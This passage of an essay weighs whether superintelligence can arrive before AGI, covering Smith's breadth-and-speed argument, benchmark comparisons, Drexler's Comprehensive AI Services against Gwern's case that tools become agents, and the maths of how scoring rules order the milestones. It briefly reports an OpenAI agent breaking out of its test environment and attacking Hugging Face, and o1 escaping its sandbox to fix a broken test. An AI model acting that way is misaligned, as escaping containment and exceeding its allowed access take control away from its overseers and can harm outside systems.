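Smith's essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026) argues that language models let computers apply their superior memory and calculating speed to most intellectual work. For decades, computers could use these advantages only on narrow tasks, because they couldn't follow a request in ordinary language or find the important pattern in a messy document. Language models can now do such things at roughly the human level. The combined system can read a scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once and work without sleep, none of which a person can do.

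This argument doesn't depend on AI reasoning better than people do. Smith thinks AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at judgement or taste, possibly because people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a film.

Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Smith answers that people are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memories than people, and rabbits can tell sounds apart more finely, but nobody concludes that people aren't really intelligent, and these weaknesses didn't stop people from taking over the planet.

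### Breadth

The best-known test of breadth is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. About a thousand experts contributed, and the organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Claude Fable 5 later scored 55.5% on the text-only questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

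Even a perfect set of answers wouldn't score 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other physics tests have similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and concluded that the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated, leaving little room to show further improvement.

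Probably no individual could come close to scoring 65% on the exam, though that mark may look mediocre. The physics category has 182 questions. Answering them all correctly would take far more knowledge of physics than most physicists have, and a physicist who did so but got everything else wrong would score 7%.

Human scores on another test, GPQA Diamond, show how narrow expertise is. The test has 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant subject got 65%, while skilled people from outside it got 34%, even with access to the web. If the three subjects counted equally, somebody with a doctorate in one of them would average about 44% on the whole test, compared with 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

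Models also achieve scores equivalent to a gold medal at the international school olympiads in physics, chemistry and biology, according to *ScienceArena* (2026). The best models beat the human winner in physics and biology, but the chemistry winner stayed well ahead on problems with the hardest molecular structures. This breadth extends beyond exams. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

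All these comparisons are between a model and one person at a time. The experts who wrote Humanity's Last Exam would beat every model if they took it together, since they supplied the answers. Models know more than any individual, but the exam can't show that they know more than an organised group.

### Speed and parallel copies

Language models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Assume that a person reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A person would need 52 hours to read that much. If the model needs five minutes, the comparison looks like this:

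| | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| One copy of the model | 3,300 | 103 |
| 1,000 copies | 3.3 million | 103,000 |

One copy reads about 600 times as fast as the person and writes about 116 times as fast. Models can also find particular items in very long texts. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of this with texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens.

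Raw speed exaggerates the advantage, however, because the model writes a lot of reasoning before it answers. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, long enough to write about 200,000 words. If an expert needed an eight-hour day for the same task, the model would be 11 times as fast rather than 116 times.

Running many copies makes the speed advantage large again. At $26.54 per task, a company could run 1,000 such tasks in parallel for about $26,500 and have all the results in 44 minutes. One expert would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes another benefit of copying. Human teams often have to wait for the one member who understands some part of a project, but a team of AIs could copy that member.

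No single copy of a model takes in everything that a group of copies reads, though. If a field has 5,000 papers of 8,000 words each, one person would need almost 350 eight-hour days to read them. Fifty-four copies of the model could do it in five minutes for about $430, but each would read only about 93 of them. Another copy would then have to combine their summaries, and a summary can easily omit a detail that matters only in light of a paper another copy read. Smith's claim about reading a literature in minutes is therefore true of a group of copies, and the fair comparison is with a group of people. Fifty-four people would still need more than six days.

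A model can also get credit for speed that comes from its equipment. Smith describes a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. An admirer he quotes says the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, whereas a researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. But a researcher with the same robots could also test thousands. A fair comparison would give both the same laboratory and see which chose better experiments.

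### Predicting the next word

Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a text, but most comparisons with people use tasks that this training didn't directly target. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the training task itself. Sixty people guessed random web passages one token at a time, seeing the correct answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even the smallest model, GPT-Neo-125M, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, were still close to the average.

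Accuracy takes only the top guess into account, whereas models learn to give a probability to every possible token. A fuller measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is left choosing between, so lower is better. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people two candidates at a time, one of them the real next token and the other a suggestion from a small model, and asked how likely each was. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, ratios like these determine the probability h(y) that a person gives to the real token y:

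$$h(y) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose there were only three tokens, and a person judged one wrong token to be half as likely as the real one and the other a quarter as likely. These relative likelihoods add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the real token would have a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%. For a full vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from a sample of plausible tokens. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

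Part of the gap comes from how the tests were designed. Many tokens are odd fragments of words, and the gap in accuracy shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In the perplexity game, players could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at stating precise probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues still think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat much larger models.

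GPT-2 was therefore probably superhuman at predicting text in 2019, although it wrote less coherently than people do. Prediction requires weighing every plausible continuation, not just finding one good one as coherent writing does. Predicting web text can also require more knowledge than a person could remember, so the experiments are some further evidence of breadth. They are very weak evidence for the other half of Smith's argument, that models reason at the human level, because nobody thinks GPT-2 reasoned that well.

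### Libraries, calculators and brittle skills

A library covers more subjects than any person knows, and a calculator does arithmetic faster than any person, but people don't call either of them superintelligent. *AGI Progress Report* compared the superhuman abilities of much older models to a calculator's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, describes a similar view that AI systems are more like writing, markets or libraries, which let people use what others have learned, than like individual minds.

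Mollick replies that calculators are different because language models do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them to do. This seems right. Libraries are different too, because a library can't work out an answer that isn't in its books, and the experts designed Humanity's Last Exam so that a quick web search wouldn't find the answers.

In a better version of the objection, François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, argues that people can already get most of a machine's speed and memory from external tools, so AI should be compared with people who have computers. Smith replies in a later essay on his blog, Noahpinion, that people can share only what they can put into words, whereas AI can work with patterns too complicated for anyone to explain. Language may be one example, since models learned to use it although linguists never found simple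 laws for it. Smith suggests that economics or turbulence might be others, but this is still a conjecture.

Mitchell also criticises the evidence that models reason as well as people. She cites research at Apple in which models did substantially worse on simple word problems when the researchers added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Models may also have seen test questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Exams such as the bar exam are also designed for candidates who haven't memorised much of the internet.

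Newer results resolve some of these objections. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments where memorised answers are of little use. It was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and the president of the foundation that runs the test described this as effectively human parity. Smith's argument requires only human parity. But Mitchell also objects that companies compare models with people on benchmarks rather than over long periods of real work, and a higher benchmark score can't resolve that objection.

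### The missing discoveries

Someone with expert knowledge of every field would presumably often notice that one field had already solved another's problem. If language models have this breadth, we would expect them to have made many such discoveries.

Smith mentions a Google project in which a model used theorems from geometry to make progress on questions about algorithms. A physicist who commented on his essay at Noahpinion asks GPT whether a concept exists in other disciplines, and gets a list of the names each field uses for it. Another reader wasn't sure people had seen much of this kind of use yet.

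Some such connections have been very valuable. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a connection between two distant areas of mathematics. Gerhard Frey had noticed that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a very strange elliptic curve. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model had formalised the proof in 30 hours. This is an extraordinary feat, but Frey had found the connection decades earlier.

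Models might make few such discoveries simply because people ask them narrow questions. A thousand specialities form 499,500 pairs, and at the price per task given above, a company could have a model look for connections in every pair for about $13 million. Somebody would then have to judge which of the half a million reports were worth following up. If judging them is the real obstacle, the models have enough knowledge but not enough judgement, and more breadth wouldn't help much. The shortage of discoveries would then also be weak evidence against Smith, who never claimed that the models' judgement was superhuman.

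### Steps that a model can't do

Speed and copies are useless for a step that the model can't do at all. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success, but more attempts don't help if the chance on each is zero. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for a business plan.

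Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so the formula is too optimistic when p is an average over many problems. In one of OpenAI's tests, models have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. This suggests that many of the remaining tasks were close to impossible for it. Astra solved 88.0% on its first attempt and 99.2% within four, so here a better model helped more than extra attempts with the old one.

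Sometimes work is limited by something other than the speed of thought. Second Thoughts gives the example of a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane, and says that a million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time waiting for experimental results. Smith agrees that the economy has changed remarkably little so far, but he still expects large gains, mainly because companies can keep adding copies of the AI and, eventually, robots.

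### Whether to call it superintelligence

Some of Smith's readers accept his facts but object to his use of the word "superintelligence." One pointed out that people don't normally use the term for a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks, and by the usual definitions that reader is right. Another asked why scientists were still working on their projects if they could just tell a superintelligence to do them.

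Smith could reply that the definition is too strict, because people didn't need to beat chimpanzees at every task to dominate them. But whether the comparison holds depends on which tasks AI is weak at. People are worse than chimpanzees at some memory tasks but far better at planning and cooperating over many years, and those abilities were much of what they needed to dominate chimpanzees. Current AI has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Smith himself thinks AI would need permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and fully automated AI production before it could take control of the planet.

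The same gap came up in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman and Elon Musk both said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the AI hadn't set its own goals and couldn't sustain itself. It was still trying to complete a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

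## The view that superhuman services can arrive without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get everything they expect from a superintelligence without building a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which does one kind of task, possibly far better than any person. Some of these services build new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task that anyone wants done. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Critics reply that agents able to act for themselves will outcompete specialised tools.

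Drexler accepts that many services will be agents in the ordinary sense, such as a program that drives a car. But he sees no need for an "AGI agent", a single system that has every ability, rewrites itself and pursues its own long-term goals.

### Bounded tasks

Drexler begins with the fact that most useful tasks call for a limited result, in a limited time, with limited resources. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job ends once it has translated the text, so the task doesn't reward planning beyond that point.

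Drexler expects that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less likely it is to do dangerous things, contrary to a common worry. If developers optimise a translator for both quality and economy, they remove any computation that doesn't improve the translation. He says this leaves such components no spare capacity for plans such as world domination.

However, limiting a system's task doesn't automatically limit how it does the task. Optimisation removes only effort that doesn't help, so it can keep useful methods that developers never intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was also working on a task that people had given it. Drexler expects developers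 to notice surprising behaviour and avoid the designs that produce it. His argument is also much stronger for a translator that can only output text than for an agent with internet access.

### Automating research piece by piece

I. J. Good imagined an intelligence explosion in which a machine designs better machines. Drexler thinks the same feedback could happen without any machine improving itself:

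1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Anyone who thinks some research will always need people can reject the first step, but people who expect a self-improving AGI can't easily do so, because such an AGI would have to do all the same research.

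Drexler adds that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and that no single job requires every ability. By 2019 researchers had already used automated search to find better designs for neural networks and for the procedures that adjust them during training. People still had to define what to search through, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time, but each improvement could still speed up the next.

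This is also why he expects services to come before AGI agents. Anyone building a self-improving agent would need software that was already very good at developing AI, and could use it to speed up ordinary research first. Drexler writes that superhuman services "will (or readily could)" precede superhuman agents. The words in brackets weaken the claim considerably, since a company that had the software might build the agent straight away. He acknowledges that services would make AGI agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it.

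### Generality in a collection

Drexler sees general intelligence as essentially the ability to develop new abilities. A person learns a skill and uses it with the same brain, but in software one system can do the learning and another can do the work. For example, a development system could produce a tax program that never learns anything after its release. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". His point is that a collection of services is general if one of them can build any missing service, even if none of them is general on its own.

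Something has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that a task's vector is close to those of the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t\rVert \, \lVert s\rVert}$$

Here t is the task and s is the service. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose three numbers measure how much a task involves language, images and chemistry, and that translating a chemistry paper is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8, and a photo labeller at (0, 1, 0) scores 0. A scientific translator at (0.7, 0, 0.7) scores 0.99, so the task goes to it. If no service scores well, the task goes to a service that builds services. Real systems use tens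 to thousands of numbers, and Drexler notes that the Chinese retailer Alibaba already used this kind of matching to recommend products from among billions.

Human organisations work in a similar way. A chemical company can design, finance and run a plant that no employee could manage alone. The economist E. Glen Weyl goes further, saying that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Superintelligence would then have arrived thousands of years before AGI, but in a much looser sense than usual. Susan Schneider's "global brain", a network of linked AI systems, is closer to Drexler's idea.

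Drexler says that a broad, integrated collection of services would constitute general artificial intelligence, even without a general agent. The argument from meaning therefore applies to a complete set of services as it would to a single machine, and the set wouldn't be a superintelligence that arrived before AGI. An incomplete collection matters more to the order of arrival, because many of its services could be superhuman while other tasks had no service.

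### Why tools might give way to agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a charity researcher, proposed that advanced AI could work as a tool, much as Google Maps finds a good route and the driver decides whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people won't be content with tools for long. The "want" in the title stands for competitive pressure.

Part of the pressure is economic, because people slow down fast work such as automated trading and can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Most users also want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for driving directions, for example, would rather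 be driven to the destination.

Gwern's more unusual argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 by testing whether points lie above or below it. To locate the threshold to within a thousandth, it needs roughly a thousand or more randomly chosen points, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Real problems are rarely this simple, but the Go program AlphaGo also benefited from producing its own data. It first learned to predict moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

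Gwern also offers a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so the option to act can't make it worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, so a tool may still be the better product at a given price.

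*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool might turn into an agent. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan using the available resources, the tool itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### How much the two sides disagree

Much of Gwern's argument about intelligence is compatible with Drexler's picture, because Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a network giving more weight to certain parts of its input and a training program picking the next example. A translation service could do both and still stop when the translation was finished. Drexler also points out that rewards shape a system during training, but the finished system can work without receiving any. Gwern gives good reasons to let systems make choices, but not to put all the choices in one system or to give it long-term goals.

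The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler accepts that machines will take over decisions when speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because speed matters less there and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead. For example, the United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes extremely fast responses.

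Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, isn't convinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice no longer has a useful role. Companies might then combine their services into one system that runs everything and give it a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Drexler is probably right that people at the top will try to keep their authority, since they would have little reason to give it up. But the managers below them could still lose their jobs, because their employers might gain a lot by replacing them.

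Ngo also doubts that services can divide up every task. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. Many tasks also use the same mental abilities, so one system with those abilities might be more efficient than many services that each had to acquire them. Ngo argues that powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

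Drexler replies that some kinds of work have little in common. Organic chemists and financial managers don't need to share most of what they know, and a single system that did both jobs would need similar divisions inside it, where they would be harder to see. He cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "experts", which specialised during training. A managing component selected several of them for each fragment of a sentence.

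This example supports Ngo at least as much as Drexler. Ngo's view leaves room for the possibility that a capable AI might have specialised parts, but he denies that parts with roles that people have specified, or can even understand, will compete with parts that emerge from training. The translation network's experts emerged from training, inside one system.

Despite these objections, Ngo is broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim about the order of events. He finds it plausible that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything as well as the best humans. For instance, AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law the way lawyers do.

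### What the market of 2025 and 2026 shows

Drexler was wrong to expect separate specialised systems. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A year later OpenAI released GPT-3, which, as Gwern describes in another essay, could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams from a few examples in its prompt, with no specialised training. The models of 2026 can do a far wider range of tasks.

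The main reason is probably that broad knowledge is expensive to train into a model, but once it is there, developers can use it for other tasks at little extra cost. Drexler's own example of a translator illustrates this. A translator that knew enough chemistry to translate any chemistry paper perfectly would already have much of what it needed to answer questions about chemistry.

Companies now sell these general models as agents that can use a computer and do work for the customer. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, as Gwern predicted.

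Even so, most of what these agents do looks like Drexler's services. OpenAI's automated research intern, for example, works on well-defined tasks under human direction. Developers also organise agents into teams, where one agent divides up a job, others do the parts and others check the results. Often all the agents are copies of one model with different instructions. The division of labour Drexler described has therefore survived, but between roles rather than separately trained systems.

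Generality doesn't have to belong to one system, although putting most of the knowledge in one model has turned out to be cheaper. The ability to complete a large project can still belong to a group made up of copies of that model, the software that connects them and the people who direct them. To do without those people, the group would need what Ngo calls an overseer, a service that manages other services through long and complex plans. He thinks an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work for an unlimited time, so it would hardly be a bounded service. If developers built a good one, the group would behave much like a general agent. Until then, AI services can be superhuman at many tasks while people still have to run the longest projects.

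## How the definition chosen decides the order

The four views differ partly because their supporters use different rules to decide when a machine with uneven abilities has reached a milestone. A machine that knows more than anyone alive but can't run a long project counts as an AGI if its strengths can make up for its weaknesses, but not if every ability has to reach the human level. The choice of rule can even decide whether superintelligence comes before AGI.

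### Two thresholds on one score

Suppose a rule turns a machine's whole profile into a single score, s. The machine becomes an AGI when s reaches a, and a superintelligence when s reaches a higher mark, b. Let T be the first moment when s is at least b. Then

$$s(T) \ge b > a$$

so at time T the machine is also an AGI. If its score started below a and rose without gaps, it passed a on the way to b, and AGI came strictly first. The two milestones can arrive together only if the score jumps from below a to b or higher.

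This holds for any score, so arbitrary weights can't reverse the order as long as both milestones use the same weights.

Superintelligence can come first only if some profile of abilities counts as superintelligent but falls short of AGI. This can happen if the two definitions combine abilities by different rules. For example, one might require an AGI to beat the typical person in all 20 domains, but require a superintelligence to far outperform people in only 17 of them. A machine that was very bad at the other three could then be a superintelligence without being an AGI. It can also happen if the definition of superintelligence leaves out some abilities that AGI requires, such as agency.

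### A worked example

Suppose intelligence consists of three abilities, and on each a typical person scores 1 and the threshold for superintelligence is 4. Today's machine scores 8 for knowledge, 2 for mathematics and 1/8 for agency, and all three scores double every year.

Under the strictest rule, only the weakest ability counts. Agency takes three doublings to go from 1/8 to 1, so the machine becomes an AGI in year 3, when its knowledge is at 64 and its mathematics at 16. Agency needs two more doublings to reach 4, so superintelligence comes in year 5.

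A more lenient rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores together and takes the cube root. Today's scores multiply to 2, and the cube root of 2 is about 1.26, so the machine is an AGI already. Its geometric mean also doubles every year, and reaches 4 after t years, where

$$2^{1/3} \times 2^{t} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 2 - \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.7$$

If superintelligence is defined by the geometric mean and AGI by the weakest ability, superintelligence therefore comes in year 1.7, well before AGI. The machine's agency is still only 40% of the human level at that point.

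Both rules belong to a family that Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to compare definitions:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the s's are the scores for n abilities, and lowering p makes the weak ones matter more. The ordinary average has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the weakest score as p falls towards minus infinity. In the example, these rules give the following dates, where a negative year means that the machine passed the mark in the past, assuming it was improving at the same rate:

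| Rule | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Year −1.8 | Year 0.2 |
| Geometric mean | Year −0.3 | Year 1.7 |
| Harmonic mean | Year 1.5 | Year 3.5 |
| Weakest ability | Year 3 | Year 5 |

AGI comes two years before superintelligence in every row. The order can reverse only if someone uses a stricter rule for AGI than for superintelligence. AGI measured by the weakest ability comes after superintelligence measured by either of the first two rules, and AGI measured by the harmonic mean comes after superintelligence measured by the ordinary average. The choice of rule also moves each date by almost five years, more than twice the gap between the milestones.

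Leaving an ability out of the definition has a similar effect. If superintelligence required only knowledge and mathematics, the machine would qualify in year 1, when its mathematics reaches 4, two years before its agency reaches the human level.

None of these rules requires the machine's mix of abilities to resemble a person's. Suppose a profile is human-like if every ability is between half and twice the human level. The highest score in such a profile is at most four times the lowest, but this machine's knowledge is always 64 times its agency. Its profile will therefore never be human-like, and it will never meet a standard like Schneider's strict AGI.

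### What depends on the units

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows what it would mean to have exactly twice as much agency as a person, but some of the results don't depend on the units. Researchers can find out when a machine's agency passes the human level just by comparing the machine with people on the same tasks, so the date of AGI by the weakest ability is the same in any units. The date of superintelligence by that rule is also the same, provided that the threshold is a definite performance, such as beating the best individual, and not just the number 4. In any units, the machine never passes through the human-like stage, because its knowledge rises above the human range before its agency reaches that range.

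The dates that come from averages are less robust. In year 3 the machine scores 64, 16 and 1, and the geometric mean is about 10, far above the mark of 4. Suppose another researcher records the cube roots of the scores for knowledge and mathematics. This leaves the human level at 1 and doesn't change which of two machines is better at either subject. But 64 becomes 4 and 16 becomes about 2.5, so the geometric mean in year 3 is only about 2.2. Superintelligence then comes in year 4.6 and the reversal disappears, although the machine is the same. Different rules can reverse the order, but whether a particular pair does may depend on how people measure the strengths.

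One natural unit is the standard deviation of human scores. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. In their two-test illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 2.0 standard deviations above the average entrant in an American school mathematics contest and 1.0 below the average person on a set of visual puzzles. Its average across the two tests was therefore 0.5 above the human level, even though it was clearly below that level on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both. Morris and colleagues also suggest counting any result beyond three standard deviations as three, which limits how far one extraordinary strength can make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

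### "Levels of AGI"

Published definitions differ in the same way as the rules in the example. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems by performance and generality. Their grid included these examples in 2023:

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
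| Competent: at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The "superhuman narrow" cell listed existing systems, while every general cell above "emerging" was empty. Superhuman performance on narrow tasks had therefore arrived before general human-level AI, but superintelligence had not yet arrived.

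A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* gives a formula for this kind of rule, which in simplified form is

$$L = \max\{\theta : \text{performance is at least } \theta \text{ on a share } 1-\delta \text{ of tasks}\}$$

Here δ is the share of tasks on which the system may do worse. If there are ten tasks and δ is 20%, the system's level is its third-lowest result, and its two worst results don't count. Morris and colleagues don't specify the share of tasks on which a system must reach a level, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, since people aren't consistently good at everything.

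If every level requires the same share of tasks, the levels are thresholds on a single score, so a superintelligence is automatically also a "competent AGI". The order could reverse only if the required share were lower for superintelligence. Morris and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a superhuman system might do things that no person can, such as communicating with animals.

"Competent AGI" is a higher standard than the typical-person definition of AGI. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The choice of comparison group matters a lot for skills like translating Finnish, which the median adult can't do at all but the median Finnish translator does very well. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the stricter comparison because employers hire specialists, not people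 at random. He reports that even a 2025 update of the paper that defines "Competent AGI" recognised only "emerging" AGI. A system could have outperformed the typical person on most tasks by then and still have been rated "emerging".

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer five levels of generality to the grid's two, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. With more levels, one system may be better but narrower than another, and the grid alone can't show which is more advanced.

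### The average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and quality of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading psychological account of human intelligence, and makes each worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

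GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which means it couldn't retain what it learned from new experiences. The total score mostly hides this, because a system with the same memory problem but perfect scores in the other nine abilities would get 90%, which sounds like nearly an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and say that other weights would also be reasonable.

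Fourati recalculated GPT-5's total with averages that penalize low scores more heavily. Starting from slightly different figures, he got 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The 16% is misleading, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and GPT-5's zero for memory makes the true result 0%. Fourati got 16% by replacing that zero with a millionth. Replacing it with a thousandth would have given about 31%.

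However, the geometric mean shows how much a complete gap matters. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, while Fourati's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. He prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. This score is less sensitive to any one choice of p, but it still depends on the range chosen.

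In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, each of the ten abilities can earn at most 10%, so a system scores 100% only with full marks in all ten. If 100% is the threshold for AGI, the average is therefore as strict as the weakest-ability rule. When the total is used to measure progress below 100%, a strength can offset a weakness. These two uses of the total may explain why Fourati criticises the scheme for letting strengths hide severe weaknesses, while Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes it as "non-compensatory in spirit".

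A total that stops at 100% can't identify a superintelligence, so Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition for that. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in only "virtually all domains", while an AGI must score the full 100%, so read literally, the two definitions could allow superintelligence to arrive before AGI. For example, one test in the scheme is to draw as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds, and this skill is worth 1% of the total. A machine that vastly outperformed people at everything else but was clumsy with a mouse could be a superintelligence with a score of 99%, and so not an AGI. This reversal is only a technicality. It could become important if the missing ability were long-term memory, but then it would also be doubtful whether the machine met Bostrom's definition.

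Other schemes limit such cases by setting minimum standards. Chojecki combines ten abilities, including planning, memory and autonomy, in a weighted geometric mean, but requires a system to meet certain minimums before it moves up a level. A minimum for agency would prevent the machine in the worked example from counting as a superintelligence in year 1.7. Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total. Their median and 99th-percentile profiles each require the weakest of the ten faculties to reach a set mark, so no system can meet the higher profile before the lower one.

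### Aguirre's "full" AGI

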